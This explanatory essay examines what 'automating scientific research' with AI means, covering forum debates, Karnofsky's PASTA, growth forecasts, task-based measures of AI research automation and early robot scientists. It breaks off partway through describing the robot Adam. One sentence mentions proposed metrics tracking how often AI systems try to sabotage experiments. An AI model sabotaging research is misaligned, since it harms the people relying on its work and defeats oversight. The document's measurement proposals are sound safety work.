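# Automating scientific research with AI, and what counts as automating it

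## Three questions inside "Can AI automate science?"

Automating scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI) means having machines do the work that scientists do: reading what others have found, proposing explanations, running experiments and judging the results. Software already does some of this work. AI researchers, philosophers and people who forecast the effects of AI disagree about whether machines could do all of it, and part of their disagreement is about words. Someone who says that AI will never automate science may mean that no machine could ever make a discovery, or may expect machines to make discoveries and object only to the word "automate".

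A short exchange in June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, separates the possible meanings. In *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, tobycrisford (2024) summarised the views of François Chollet, an AI researcher who had designed a set of puzzles that most people find easy and that the AI systems of the time mostly failed. A commenter who signs as JWS replied that much depended on whether PASTA is possible at all. PASTA, or Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, is a term coined by Holden Karnofsky of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for AI that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology. JWS thought science was probably the last thing anyone could automate, and added that this might depend on the definition of science.

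Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of advanced AI, wanted to know whether JWS meant "possible with today's kind of AI" or "possible with any algorithm that anyone will ever invent". The forum keeps the replies in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. JWS answered that brains are not magic and that human beings prove general intelligence can exist, but still doubted that science "can be 'automated'", since it is creative and open-ended. Byrnes wrote that he was confused, and offered three readings of the doubt:

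1. If someone does build a general AI one day, it will be unable to do science.
2. It will be able to do science, but this will not count as "automating science".
3. Future large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will be unable to do it.

JWS chose the objection to the word "automation", which suggested a mindless process that turns out some product. If engineers made a working digital copy of a human scientist, JWS would say that they had created a being that can do science. JWS also drew on an argument from the philosophers Karl Popper and David Deutsch that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. JWS admitted to having used terms loosely and agreed that AI is a wider category than language models, but confirmed a separate doubt about the technology. It did not seem plausible to JWS that enlarging and improving the current kind of system would produce a general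 AI. Four days after the original post, JWS set out that doubt at length in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024). The original remark about PASTA had therefore included both objections, and Byrnes could not have told from it which one he was answering.

Neither of the two doubted that some possible machine could do science. A third participant, titotal, who works in computational physics, was a little less sure. Brains and silicon chips are very different physical objects, titotal wrote, and the mind might depend on some process that chips could imitate only with impossibly large resources. Byrnes replied that what matters is how well chips could carry out the brain's operations, even if they would imitate neurons badly. When people invent quantum mechanics, he argued, their brains must be doing something like building models of the world, searching through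 them and combining them, and neurons and transistors are both awkward materials for those operations. He found it implausible that the brain's computation is more than a thousand times harder than what one consumer graphics chip does when it runs a language model. But titotal thought a gap of more than a thousandfold was quite likely, because the computing that different tasks require often varies by far more than that. Even so, titotal would be "surprised but not totally shocked" if general AI proved impossible on silicon with the Earth's resources, and nobody in the thread expressed stronger doubt.

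### The terms

AI in general is any machine system that does tasks needing intelligence, whatever its algorithm, including kinds nobody has invented yet. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, illustrated the range with two chess programs, neither of which involves language. Deep Blue followed rules written by programmers. It checked each legal move and scored the resulting position by a formula in which, say, taking the opponent's queen was worth nine points. AlphaZero relied mainly on a neural network, a very large set of numbers that represent the strengths of connections between simple units. It played against itself, at first with random moves, and after each game a training procedure adjusted the numbers slightly, until the network could estimate from a position which side was likely to win.

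A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the network to produce answers that scored well. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

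An LLM-based system combines an LLM with other components, such as a web browser, a laboratory robot, a memory, a search procedure, programs that check its answers, or other models. It may work as one agent or as several that divide the labour. The difference between an LLM and an LLM-based system matters when someone says that "LLMs" can or cannot do research, because a network that fails alone may succeed when a checker rejects its wrong answers and it tries again. Byrnes put LLMs and the software around them (which forum members call "scaffolding") in one category. Someone who uses "LLM" to mean only the network could agree with him about what a system achieved but disagree about whether an LLM achieved it.

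People also treat LLMs as if they were all of AI. Byrnes complained of two resulting inferences, which he said he had seen computer science professors make. One is that LLMs will transform the world because AI will sooner or later, and the other is that AI never will because LLMs never will. Byrnes accepts both premises but rejects both conclusions. His doubt about LLMs doesn't depend on them ceasing to improve. In a June 2026 note at the top of an older post, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he gave the example of chess engines, which get stronger with every version but still won't take over the world.

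A general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ in what they stress. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses Wikipedia's definition, a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human can. Chollet, as quoted by tobycrisford, says the point of general intelligence is to cope with situations for which nothing has prepared you. A machine that had practised every existing job in advance might come close to meeting the Wikipedia definition and still fall short of Chollet's. This difference matters for research because a scientist's next problem is often one that nobody has met before.

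Transformative AI is a term for effects, and it leaves open what sort of machine produces them. Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. Since that leaves much to judgement, he added three more specific descriptions, any one of which would do:

- AI that can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
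- AI that can do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of the transition.

The description that mentions scientists is about what AI could do without people. Karnofsky expected that human scientists might keep working alongside such systems and make faster progress that way. He also allowed that AI could transform the world while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences. For the same reason, he later wrote that PASTA could be narrower than a general AI. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)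 compared four definitions in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous.

### The parts of a research project

"Science" needs taking apart as well, because a machine may do some of it and not the rest. A typical project includes the following work, though seldom in so neat an order:

1. Choosing a problem: deciding which question is worth years of effort and has some chance of an answer.
2. Finding out what others already know, and which of their results to trust.
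3. Forming a hypothesis, that is, a proposed answer definite enough to be wrong.
4. Designing a test whose outcome would differ if the hypothesis were false.
5. Getting the means: money, instruments, materials, permissions.
6. Carrying out the test.
7. Interpreting the outcome, which includes asking whether a dirty sample or a faulty instrument explains it.
8. Revising the hypothesis, the test or sometimes the problem itself, and going round again.
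9. Convincing other scientists: writing the work up, answering critics, and giving others what they need to repeat it.

How much each question matters depends on the field. A mathematician needs little equipment, and a colleague can check a finished proof line by line. A biologist studying aging may spend a week designing an experiment and then a year waiting for the animals to age.

Writers on automation tend to name some parts of research and omit others. In one of his 2016 examples, Karnofsky describes AI systems that analyse the literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, but he does not say who carries out the experiments. His essay on PASTA has a longer list, with AIs that write papers, AIs that criticise designs, AIs that judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs that share out the work. On the forum, titotal imagined a company head asking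 a machine for a material with a certain property. The machine then does the background research, chooses the steps, carries them out, analyses the results and publishes. This covers nearly a whole project, but the company head chose the problem, and publishing a result does not ensure that anyone is persuaded by it.

### One machine and two answers

Suppose a foundation asks a machine for a drug against a parasite that causes blindness. The machine reads the published work, proposes that the parasite depends on a certain enzyme, designs three hundred molecules to block that enzyme, and sends instructions to robots that make and test them. The molecules block the enzyme but the parasite survives, so the machine discards its hypothesis. It then finds eleven molecules in its own data that slowed the parasite for some other reason, works out the reason, and designs a better molecule, which cures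 infected mice. Its software consists of an LLM, which reads, plans and writes, and a separate neural network that predicts how molecules bind to proteins. People chose the disease, paid for the laboratory and kept it stocked, and people will run the trials in patients.

Ruth and Daniel have read the complete log and dispute nothing in it. Ruth says that AI has automated this piece of drug research because the machine did what a team of chemists and biologists used to do, and people use the same word when a loom takes over from a weaver. Daniel says the loom is the wrong comparison because it repeats a procedure that somebody worked out beforehand, whereas this machine gave up one idea and found another. In his view, its builders have made a new scientist and automated nothing. Both believe that a machine can do science. They disagree about what "automated" means, so further entries in the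 log would not settle their dispute.

Daniel might have had a different reason for his "no". Perhaps he has no objection to the word but thinks that science includes choosing the disease, which people did, and persuading doctors, which people have yet to do. Then he and Ruth disagree about what counts as "science". They could also agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an LLM found the drug. Ruth might say yes, because the LLM directed everything, and Daniel might say no, because it would have failed without the network that predicts binding.

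Ruth and Daniel would disagree about something testable if Ruth expected the machine to do as well on a disease that scientists have published almost nothing about, and Daniel expected it to fail. They could then try the machine on such a disease.

### Why forecasters care

Much of the interest in these questions comes from people trying to predict how fast the world will change. Karnofsky's argument starts from a feedback loop in which new ideas make it possible to support more people, who then have more ideas. Computers already help with invention but cannot do all of it, so the pace is still limited by how fast the human population grows. Machines that could do all the work of researchers would remove that limit. Their owners could copy them, run them faster, and use them to find cheaper ways to make more. The result, Karnofsky argued, could be explosive progress in science and technology.

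The argument depends heavily on the word "all". If reading, planning and writing take up one year of a two-year project, and a machine does them in a day, the project still takes about a year. The steps that remain slow are a bottleneck, because they limit the speed of the whole project however fast the other steps become.

The three readings of JWS's doubt matter to a forecaster to very different degrees. If no machine could ever do science, Karnofsky's loop never starts. If some machine could but LLMs cannot, the loop may still start, at a date that depends on when somebody finds another method. Whether the result deserves the name "automation" does not by itself change the forecast, and Karnofsky's definitions deliberately set aside whether the machine has anything like human consciousness. But JWS's case for refusing the name included a claim about speed that doesn't depend on what the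 machine is called. JWS wrote that a digital scientist would still have to sample the world, design experiments and wait for physical results, so some discoveries might come quickly and later ones slowly.

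## Automation as machines taking over researchers' tasks

When Ruth said that the machine had automated a piece of drug research, she was using the task definition. On this definition, machines have automated science to the extent that they do the tasks researchers used to do. It doesn't matter how a machine does a task or whether it understands what it is doing.

People already use "automation" this way about other work. A "computer" was once a person who calculated tables of figures by hand, and when electronic machines took over the job, nobody first had to settle whether they understood arithmetic. The definition would also help in arguments about science, because people who disagree about creativity can still read the log and agree on who wrote the code, who ran the experiment and who noticed that a sample was dirty. Forecasters can use it without settling the nature of discovery. If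 a shortage of researchers is holding science back, they need to know which parts of the work still require a person.

### Karnofsky's PASTA

The most ambitious version of the task definition is PASTA, Karnofsky's 2021 name for AI that can "essentially" take over "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". The word "needed" excludes anything scientists do that progress doesn't depend on. "Essentially" allows for some exceptions, though Karnofsky doesn't say how many. PASTA could be a single system or a collection of systems, none of which could do the whole job alone. It can also be narrower than general AI, so it might be able to design vaccines and engines but not run a primary school.

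The definition also doesn't require any particular algorithm. To help readers picture such a system, Karnofsky sketched how developers might build one with roughly the machine learning of 2021. In the crudest version, an AI plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers, adding notes to a file, writing instructions for experiments and designing manufacturing processes. Human judges rate how much its work speeds up science, and training reinforces the behavior that earns high ratings.

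Karnofsky called this wildly impractical. He thought it more likely that many different systems would take on different jobs, each earning its own revenue, until some set of them could do everything in research that had required a human. Some might first acquire general skills through a huge amount of trial and error, and then learn a science from textbooks about as efficiently as a student does. In that case, PASTA could arrive without anyone having set out to build it, and perhaps without anyone being able to say exactly when it arrived.

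### More ideas, more AI researchers, more ideas

Step by step, the feedback loop that Karnofsky expects from PASTA runs as follows:

1. Researchers, human or artificial, find an idea that makes AI researchers cheaper to run or better at their work.
2. The owners use the saving to run more AI researchers.
3. The larger workforce has more ideas, some of which again make AI researchers cheaper or better.
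4. Those ideas pay for a further enlargement, and the loop goes round again.

Karnofsky thinks it would be enough for the systems to match people at finding ways to make more such systems. They don't have to be smarter than people or redesign their own minds.

A similar loop once worked through human population growth. In David Roodman's model for Open Philanthropy, a larger world economy can innovate more, so its next doubling may take less time than its last. If such growth continued, the economy would become infinite at a definite date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues concluded the same about world population and, evidently as a joke, dated the event to Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has fallen since. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so new ideas no longer led to more people who could have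 ideas. AI could restore the link, because money can buy computers that run AI researchers.

Whether the restored loop explodes depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose a thousand AI researchers need one year to discover how to run twice as many for the same money. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, two thousand will manage it in six months, and four thousand will manage the one after that in three. If nothing else got in the way, the number of researchers would grow without limit within two years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes a year and growth is fast but steady. If each takes three times as much work, the second doubling takes a year and a half, the third takes two and a quarter, and the loop slows down.

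The historical record shows that ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could cause explosive growth, notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last eighty years while output per person has grown at only a constant rate. He still considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. The historical record isn't enough to predict which will happen, because during those eighty years nobody could turn a good idea directly into more researchers.

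### Cotra's growth test

Karnofsky's essay loosely describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. For a fuller definition, he referred readers to a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, which forecasts such AI by comparing the computation it might need with that done by biological brains. Cotra counts software as transformative if it makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that people use it wherever that would be profitable. Davidson restates this in the Open Philanthropy report as world output growing by about 20 to 30% a year. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in less than three years at 30%.

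The assumption about use means that a ban wouldn't stop the software from counting. Cotra's definition is therefore about what software could do to the economy, while PASTA is about what software could do in research. Karnofsky believes PASTA would produce the kind of growth Cotra describes, but this is a prediction, and either could occur without the other. Machines that took over most ordinary labour might speed up growth enormously while people still did the science. PASTA might also exist in an economy that grew at the usual rate because something other than a lack of researchers limited growth.

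That makes it harder to combine forecasts. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes and mostly endorses a footnote in which Karnofsky wrote that the technical reports he relied on all give probabilities for something at least as capable as PASTA, so those probabilities should, if anything, be too low for PASTA itself. This holds only if whatever meets Cotra's growth test can also do all the research. A large number of cheap robots might meet the test without being able to do all the research.

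### Vinding's objections

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who doubts that AI will cause explosive growth, criticised both terms in a comment on a later essay in Karnofsky's series, starting with "transformative AI". By some datings, the Industrial Revolution lasted from about 1760 to 1840, and the world economy almost tripled in those eighty years. In the eighty years from 1940 to 2020, it grew about thirtyfold. If "transformative" means having an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, Vinding argued, the software of the computer age may already qualify.

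Cotra's test is more precise, but Vinding thought it had its own faults. If growth became ten times faster, economists would have to show that software was the cause, and even the Industrial Revolution arguably had several causes of similar importance. The test also excludes slow routes to a world that most people would call transformed. Vinding imagined growth falling to 1% a year and staying there for 150 years. The economy would be only about four and a half times larger, but AI could by then have changed everything that people worry about, including through "lock-in", where one set of values becomes permanently entrenched. He had made the same point about lock-in in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), and added that slow growth might give people more time to influence the outcome.

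He objected that the definition of PASTA doesn't say how large a speed-up it requires, so automating every activity "needed to speed up" science could make science slightly faster or a thousand times faster. He also argued that machines already do most of the calculation, illustration, simulation and manufacturing that science needs, and that a scientist from an earlier age might well say people had automated the vast majority of the work. If the trend continues, the step from 90% to 99% could take years and leave growth about the same. Believing that fully automated science is inevitable is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think an explosion likely.

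Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was vague. He wouldn't ask superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting well-defined events, to forecast it, but he had found no better way to describe something he thought important. He also noted that Cotra had allowed, in a footnote, for AI that transforms the world without the growth she describes. On PASTA, he believed that there was "a degree of automation" at which science would move dramatically faster than it ever has. He said this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven, and based it on the feedback loop, on Roodman's model with the limit on population removed, and on the enormous potential of certain technologies. Vinding replied that it is odd to forecast the year a concept will arrive if the concept is too vague for superforecasters.

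Karnofsky's answer makes an important concession, that the dramatic speed-up is no longer part of the definition of PASTA. It is now a separate claim about the world, which needs its own evidence. His answer also replaces "all" with an unspecified degree. If machines came to do 99% of research and growth stayed ordinary, he could say that 99% was not the degree he meant, and nobody could show him to be wrong unless he had named a degree in advance. He did not answer the point about the gradual step from 90% to 99%. He could have accepted it without much damage to his argument, because his loop requires that people stop being the limit on research, whether that happens after decades of slow change or after one sudden advance.

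### Whether people are the main limit

The quarrel about definitions reflects an underlying disagreement about economics. Vinding describes the two sides in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*. In his first model, human cognitive abilities are by far the main driver of technological progress and the main limit on it, so growth explodes once machines surpass them. In the second, which he prefers, the human mind is one bottleneck among many. Progress in 1950 also depended on combustion engines and telecommunications, and if they had vanished, growth would have stopped until somebody reinvented them. Vinding lists Chollet among those whose views mostly resemble the second model.

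He argues that history supports this view. Machines have taken over more and more of the work behind economic growth for decades, yet the world economy's growth rate has nearly halved since the 1960s, to an average of about 2.65% between 2015 and 2022. If replacing people with machines leads to explosive growth, it is hard to explain why growth slowed while machines were replacing people.

Karnofsky can answer that the size of the human population still sets the pace of economic growth, because machines can't yet do all of a researcher's work. A computer that multiplies a billion times faster than a clerk doesn't increase the number of scientists. Population growth has slowed, so Karnofsky would expect economic growth to slow too, and a commenter on Vinding's post pointed out that slower population growth accounts for a good part of the decline in economic growth. The same commenter accepted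 that growth per person has also fallen in the most developed countries, which slower population growth doesn't directly explain. On the whole, the record fits both views and is little help in deciding between them.

They differ more clearly about what would happen once people were no longer the limit. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware and energy production would soon hold progress back, and the problem would again be how to advance the entire economy. One reply is that AI would help with that too. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a researcher, whereas anyone with a trained AI can copy it as soon as there is a computer to run it on, and the copies could then work on building chip factories and power stations. But the feedback loop then requires machines to take over much more than research.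 "All the human activities needed" would have to include mining, construction and running chip factories, or the shortage would move from researchers to builders.

### All the tasks, or a share of them

Karnofsky's "all" makes automation a threshold that machines either have or haven't crossed. Other writers treat it as a matter of degree. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "automation" for any use of AI to carry out parts of AI research, from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers doing everything. Two people can therefore both be right when one says in this sense that automation is well advanced and the other, who means the threshold, says it hasn't happened.

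The two readings suit different purposes. A laboratory director deciding whom to hire next year needs to know which parts of the work machines can do now, while someone asking whether Karnofsky's loop could run without people needs to know whether machines can do all of it. A score of 90% doesn't necessarily mean that research is nine-tenths of the way to an explosion, because the last few tasks may be the slow ones.

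In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined general AI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. But he thought the more important question about the speed of change was how long it would take to reach that threshold from AI that is below human level yet already has a huge impact. That interval might last many years, and someone who watches only for the threshold will see nothing happen during it.

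A machine that can do the tasks in even one person's job may not be able to do the whole job. For *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried AI systems on parts of his own work and estimated when they would succeed. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, and the system he tried did part of it but had serious trouble with the footnotes. He expected AI to do such tasks before long, but said this didn't mean he expected to lose his job. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that the benchmarks tracking AI on economically valuable digital work can't show that AI could take over a whole occupation, because their tasks are too self-contained.

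### Which tasks, and how much each counts

Measuring what share of research machines do requires a list of the tasks that make up research. For ordinary jobs, economists use O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. They have used it to estimate how many workers' jobs LLMs might heavily affect. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why the database is too coarse to provide such a list for research. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost everything such a person does.

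Epoch AI's researchers therefore wrote their own list, from published work and brainstorming. It has six categories, which follow the cycle of research at a leading AI company, and over sixty tasks. The category called "Run", for instance, covers watching training runs and catching faults, keeping large clusters of computers healthy, and keeping models available to the public. The researchers then graded each task by how far they thought current AI had automated it:

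| Grade | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do all of it, and AI adds nothing |
| 1 | People do it, and AI is occasionally handy for looking something up or polishing text |
| 2 | People mostly drive and review everything, and AI speeds up or improves parts |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
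| 5 | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the grades quite subjective and hopes that somebody can turn an improved version into a trend line. That would require combining sixty grades into one number, which is awkward on this scale. If every task were at grade 4, the average would be four-fifths of the maximum, but a person would still have to approve every piece of work. Raising one task from 4 to 5 may matter more for Karnofsky's loop than raising ten tasks from 0 to 2.

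The result also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If machines do seven of ten tasks, their share is 70%. If an editor then splits one of the remaining three into five smaller tasks, machines do seven of fourteen, or 50%, although they do the same work as before. Epoch AI's researchers sensibly split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They also divided tasks that call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training method, more finely than others, because people disagree about whether AI can do them. A simple count of their list therefore gives taste more weight than it would have as a single item.

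One way around this is to weight each task by the hours people spend on it, but the result depends on which year's hours are used. When a machine takes over a task, the human hours spent on it fall towards zero, and so does its weight. If tasks are weighted by current hours, research could always look almost entirely unautomated, because people would spend all their time on whatever machines couldn't do. Using hours from before the machines arrived avoids that problem, but it describes a job that fewer and fewer people still have.

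New tasks cause the same problem. Chan and colleagues expect researchers to spend more of their time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, which hardly anyone did in 2020. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists the automation of some fraction of the cognitive tasks of 2020 as a possible milestone for forecasters. Fixing the date keeps the measure stable, but that fraction could approach 100% while researchers were as busy as ever with tasks from after 2020. Vinding's remark about scientists of the past makes the same point. Machines may already have automated most of the scientific tasks of 1900, but nobody concludes that scientists have nothing left to do.

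Karnofsky's wording covers new tasks better than a fixed list would, since "needed" refers to whatever progress requires at the time. If people have to check the AI's work, checking is a human activity needed for progress, so PASTA must do it. Later in the same essay he is less careful, and describes AI that can do everything that "formerly required a human". Machines could meet that description while thousands of people still had to check their results, and this checking would be the bottleneck.

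Some tasks disappear without any machine taking them over. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo summarising a project's main results, which AI systems might not need if they could communicate in other ways. Its researchers also warn that future systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and that a task list based on how humans work would not capture that progress. The most useful record would probably keep two scores, one for a list fixed at some date and one for a list revised every year. A large gap between the two scores would mean the job had changed greatly since that date.

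### What a company could measure

A company can also look for signs of automation in its own records, without needing a complete list of tasks. Chan and colleagues, most of them then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose fourteen metrics for AI research. (One of them, Joe Kwon, also worked on Epoch AI's list.) Some of the fourteen are about safety, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The metrics relevant to the extent of automation include tests of AI on research tasks, surveys of staff, and records of how researchers spend their time, how many researchers the company employs, how it spends its money, and what it lets AI do unsupervised.

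Tests are the easiest way to check whether AI can do a researcher's task, and most existing ones cover software engineering. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, so these tests mostly measure the work they expected to be automated first. A better test would compare AI alone, people alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. If people working with AI did no better than AI alone, that would be good evidence that the task didn't need people. But such trials are expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the people are.

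Surveys are cheap but unreliable. Researchers may overestimate how much a new tool helps them, then underestimate it once they are used to the tool. They may also forget to mention a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

Time records would avoid some of that. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for writing code, designing experiments, giving instructions to an AI and reviewing what it produces. A large shift in time from the first two to the last two would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and it wouldn't measure how tiring each hour was.

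The size of the research staff may be a misleading measure of automation, even though a machine that does researchers' work ought to reduce the need for researchers. Chan and colleagues explain why it may increase that need for a long time. While people are still necessary for some of the work, such as choosing the direction of research, AI makes each of them more productive and therefore more valuable, so a company might hire more. Staff numbers could then rise until shortly before the company needed nobody, which would give no warning to anyone relying on them.

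Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to computing. A rising share could mean that a company is replacing staff with machines, but it would also rise if the company trained larger models with the same staff. Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval are harder to misread. If a company lets an AI start an expensive training run without approval, it has handed over a decision that a person used to make. But the lists don't show whether the AI uses its permissions or makes good decisions. Because each metric has limits, Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. Falling staff numbers alone might reflect a bad year for funding, but a fall combined with wider permissions and fewer hours of human coding would be difficult to explain without automation.

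### The laboratory technician

All of these measures concern AI research, where most experiments run on computers. In biology or chemistry, somebody also has to thaw cells, fill plates and monitor the incubator. Karnofsky's essay leaves it unclear whether a technician's work belongs on the list. The AI in his imaginary game can write instructions for experiments but has no move for carrying them out. Yet his definition covers all the human activities needed, and a drug has to be made before it can be tested. Davidson's threshold of about 100% of cognitive tasks excludes manual work. By contrast, the developers of an early robot scientist, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes on his website, wanted more automation of "both the physical and intellectual aspects of scientific investigations".

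The best argument for leaving the technician out is that people could easily do the bench work. If AI took over the thinking, many former researchers would be free to work at the bench under its direction, and a single field could recruit more workers from the rest of the economy. It might then be years before a shortage of technicians slowed research. This argument is most convincing for a small field, because if AI were directing experiments in every science at once, all the laboratories would be competing for the same people.

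The list of tasks should include technicians' work if it is meant to show whether research still depends on the supply of people. Suppose an institute uses AI for all its planning and analysis and employs two hundred technicians to do the handling. A list of cognitive tasks might show 100% automation, but the institute would need roughly another two hundred technicians to double its experiments. The word "handling" also leaves out the scientific judgement involved. If a technician didn't notice that a culture was the wrong colour and throw it away, the AI might spend a month trying to explain a contaminated result.

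## Automation as a machine that runs the whole cycle of inquiry

Daniel refused to compare the drug-finding machine to a loom because the machine had replaced one idea with another. The cycle definition makes that ability the test of automation. People have automated science once a machine itself runs the whole loop of hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision. A machine that does only some of these steps is a tool, however much work it saves. Daniel would still dislike the word "automated", but supporters of the definition think a machine can automate a process and still revise its hypotheses.

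On this definition, science still needed scientists after machines had taken over most of the tasks scientists did in 1900 because people still connected the steps. Somebody had to look at the results, decide whether a surprising one was a discovery or an error caused by something like a dirty test tube, and choose what to try next. If a person has to make those decisions in every cycle, a faster instrument only gives that person more results to think about.

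Ross King, who led the building of two early robots that run the loop, writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that any break in the loop turns the system back into a tool. He thinks engineers have already shown that machines can do the separate parts of science, and that the remaining difficulty is integrating them. He also thinks science suits machines because "nature is honest". An experiment may be noisy or hard to understand, but the world doesn't try to deceive the experimenter as a business rival might. A machine that runs its own experiments can therefore find out that it was wrong without a person to tell it.

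### DENDRAL and BACON

The tradition began with programs that reasoned about data but could not collect it. In the 1960s and 1970s, a Stanford University team under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and weighs them, and a chemist infers from the weights how the atoms fitted together. DENDRAL generated chemically possible arrangements of the atoms, predicted the fragments each would produce, and kept the arrangements whose predicted fragments matched the measurements. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn rules for interpreting these measurements. DENDRAL performed as well as an expert within its specialty, but people chose the samples and ran the spectrometer.

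BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, searched tables of numbers for laws. Under its main rules, it reported a law when a quantity stayed constant, calculated the ratio of two quantities when they rose together, and calculated their product when one rose while the other fell. It then treated each ratio or product as a new column in the table and applied the rules again.

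These rules can lead to Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. In the table below, *D* is the planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and *P* is its orbital period in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.00 |
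| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.00 |

1. *D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. The ratio isn't constant.
2. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. This isn't constant either.
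3. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies them and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1.00 for every planet.

The cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is therefore the same for all six planets, which is Kepler's law. The program can find this without any information about what a planet is, but someone has to set how much variation still counts as constant, since the unrounded figures in the last column range from about 0.998 to 1.001.

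Somebody also has to give it the right two columns. Kepler could have tabulated the planets' colours or brightness, and nobody could calculate their distances from the Sun without first accepting that they go round it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* made this objection to machines that find equations of motion, arguing that a person who points the machine at exactly the observations that reveal the pattern is doing the cognitive labour. Langley acknowledged much of this. According to *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020), he listed the developer's jobs as formulating the problem, finding an effective way to represent it, and making the output meaningful to other scientists.

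King claims only that BACON explained part of the process of discovery, by breaking the formation of a mathematical law into operations a machine can perform. Programs of this kind have still mostly found what people already knew. In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) say the same about most automated model discovery, but list some scaling laws in plasma physics and new models of human decision-making as possible exceptions.

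### How Adam worked

In 1990 Żytkow and his colleagues connected an AI system directly to laboratory equipment, which King believes no one had done before. A program could now start a measurement that would help it choose between two explanations. King's group in Wales built its robot scientist, Adam, on this principle.

Adam studied baker's yeast, and in particular its "locally orphan" enzymes. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Biologists knew that yeast had these enzymes because the reactions took place, but they didn't know which genes carried the instructions for making them. The loop ran like this:

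1. Adam used a logical model of yeast's chemistry to find an enzyme with no known gene.
2. It looked up genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched yeast's DNA for similar ones. Each match gave it a hypothesis, that this gene encodes that enzyme.
3. It deduced a consequence. If the hypothesis was right, yeast without the gene should have trouble with the reaction, so certain nutrients should affect its growth differently from that of normal yeast.
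4. It chose which strains to grow on which nutrients, so as to separate the competing hypotheses at a low cost.
5. Its robots took the strains from a freezer, grew them and measured the growth optically over several days.
6. Its software tested whether the strains grew differently by more than chance would explain.
7. It raised or lowered the probability of each hypothesis and went round again.

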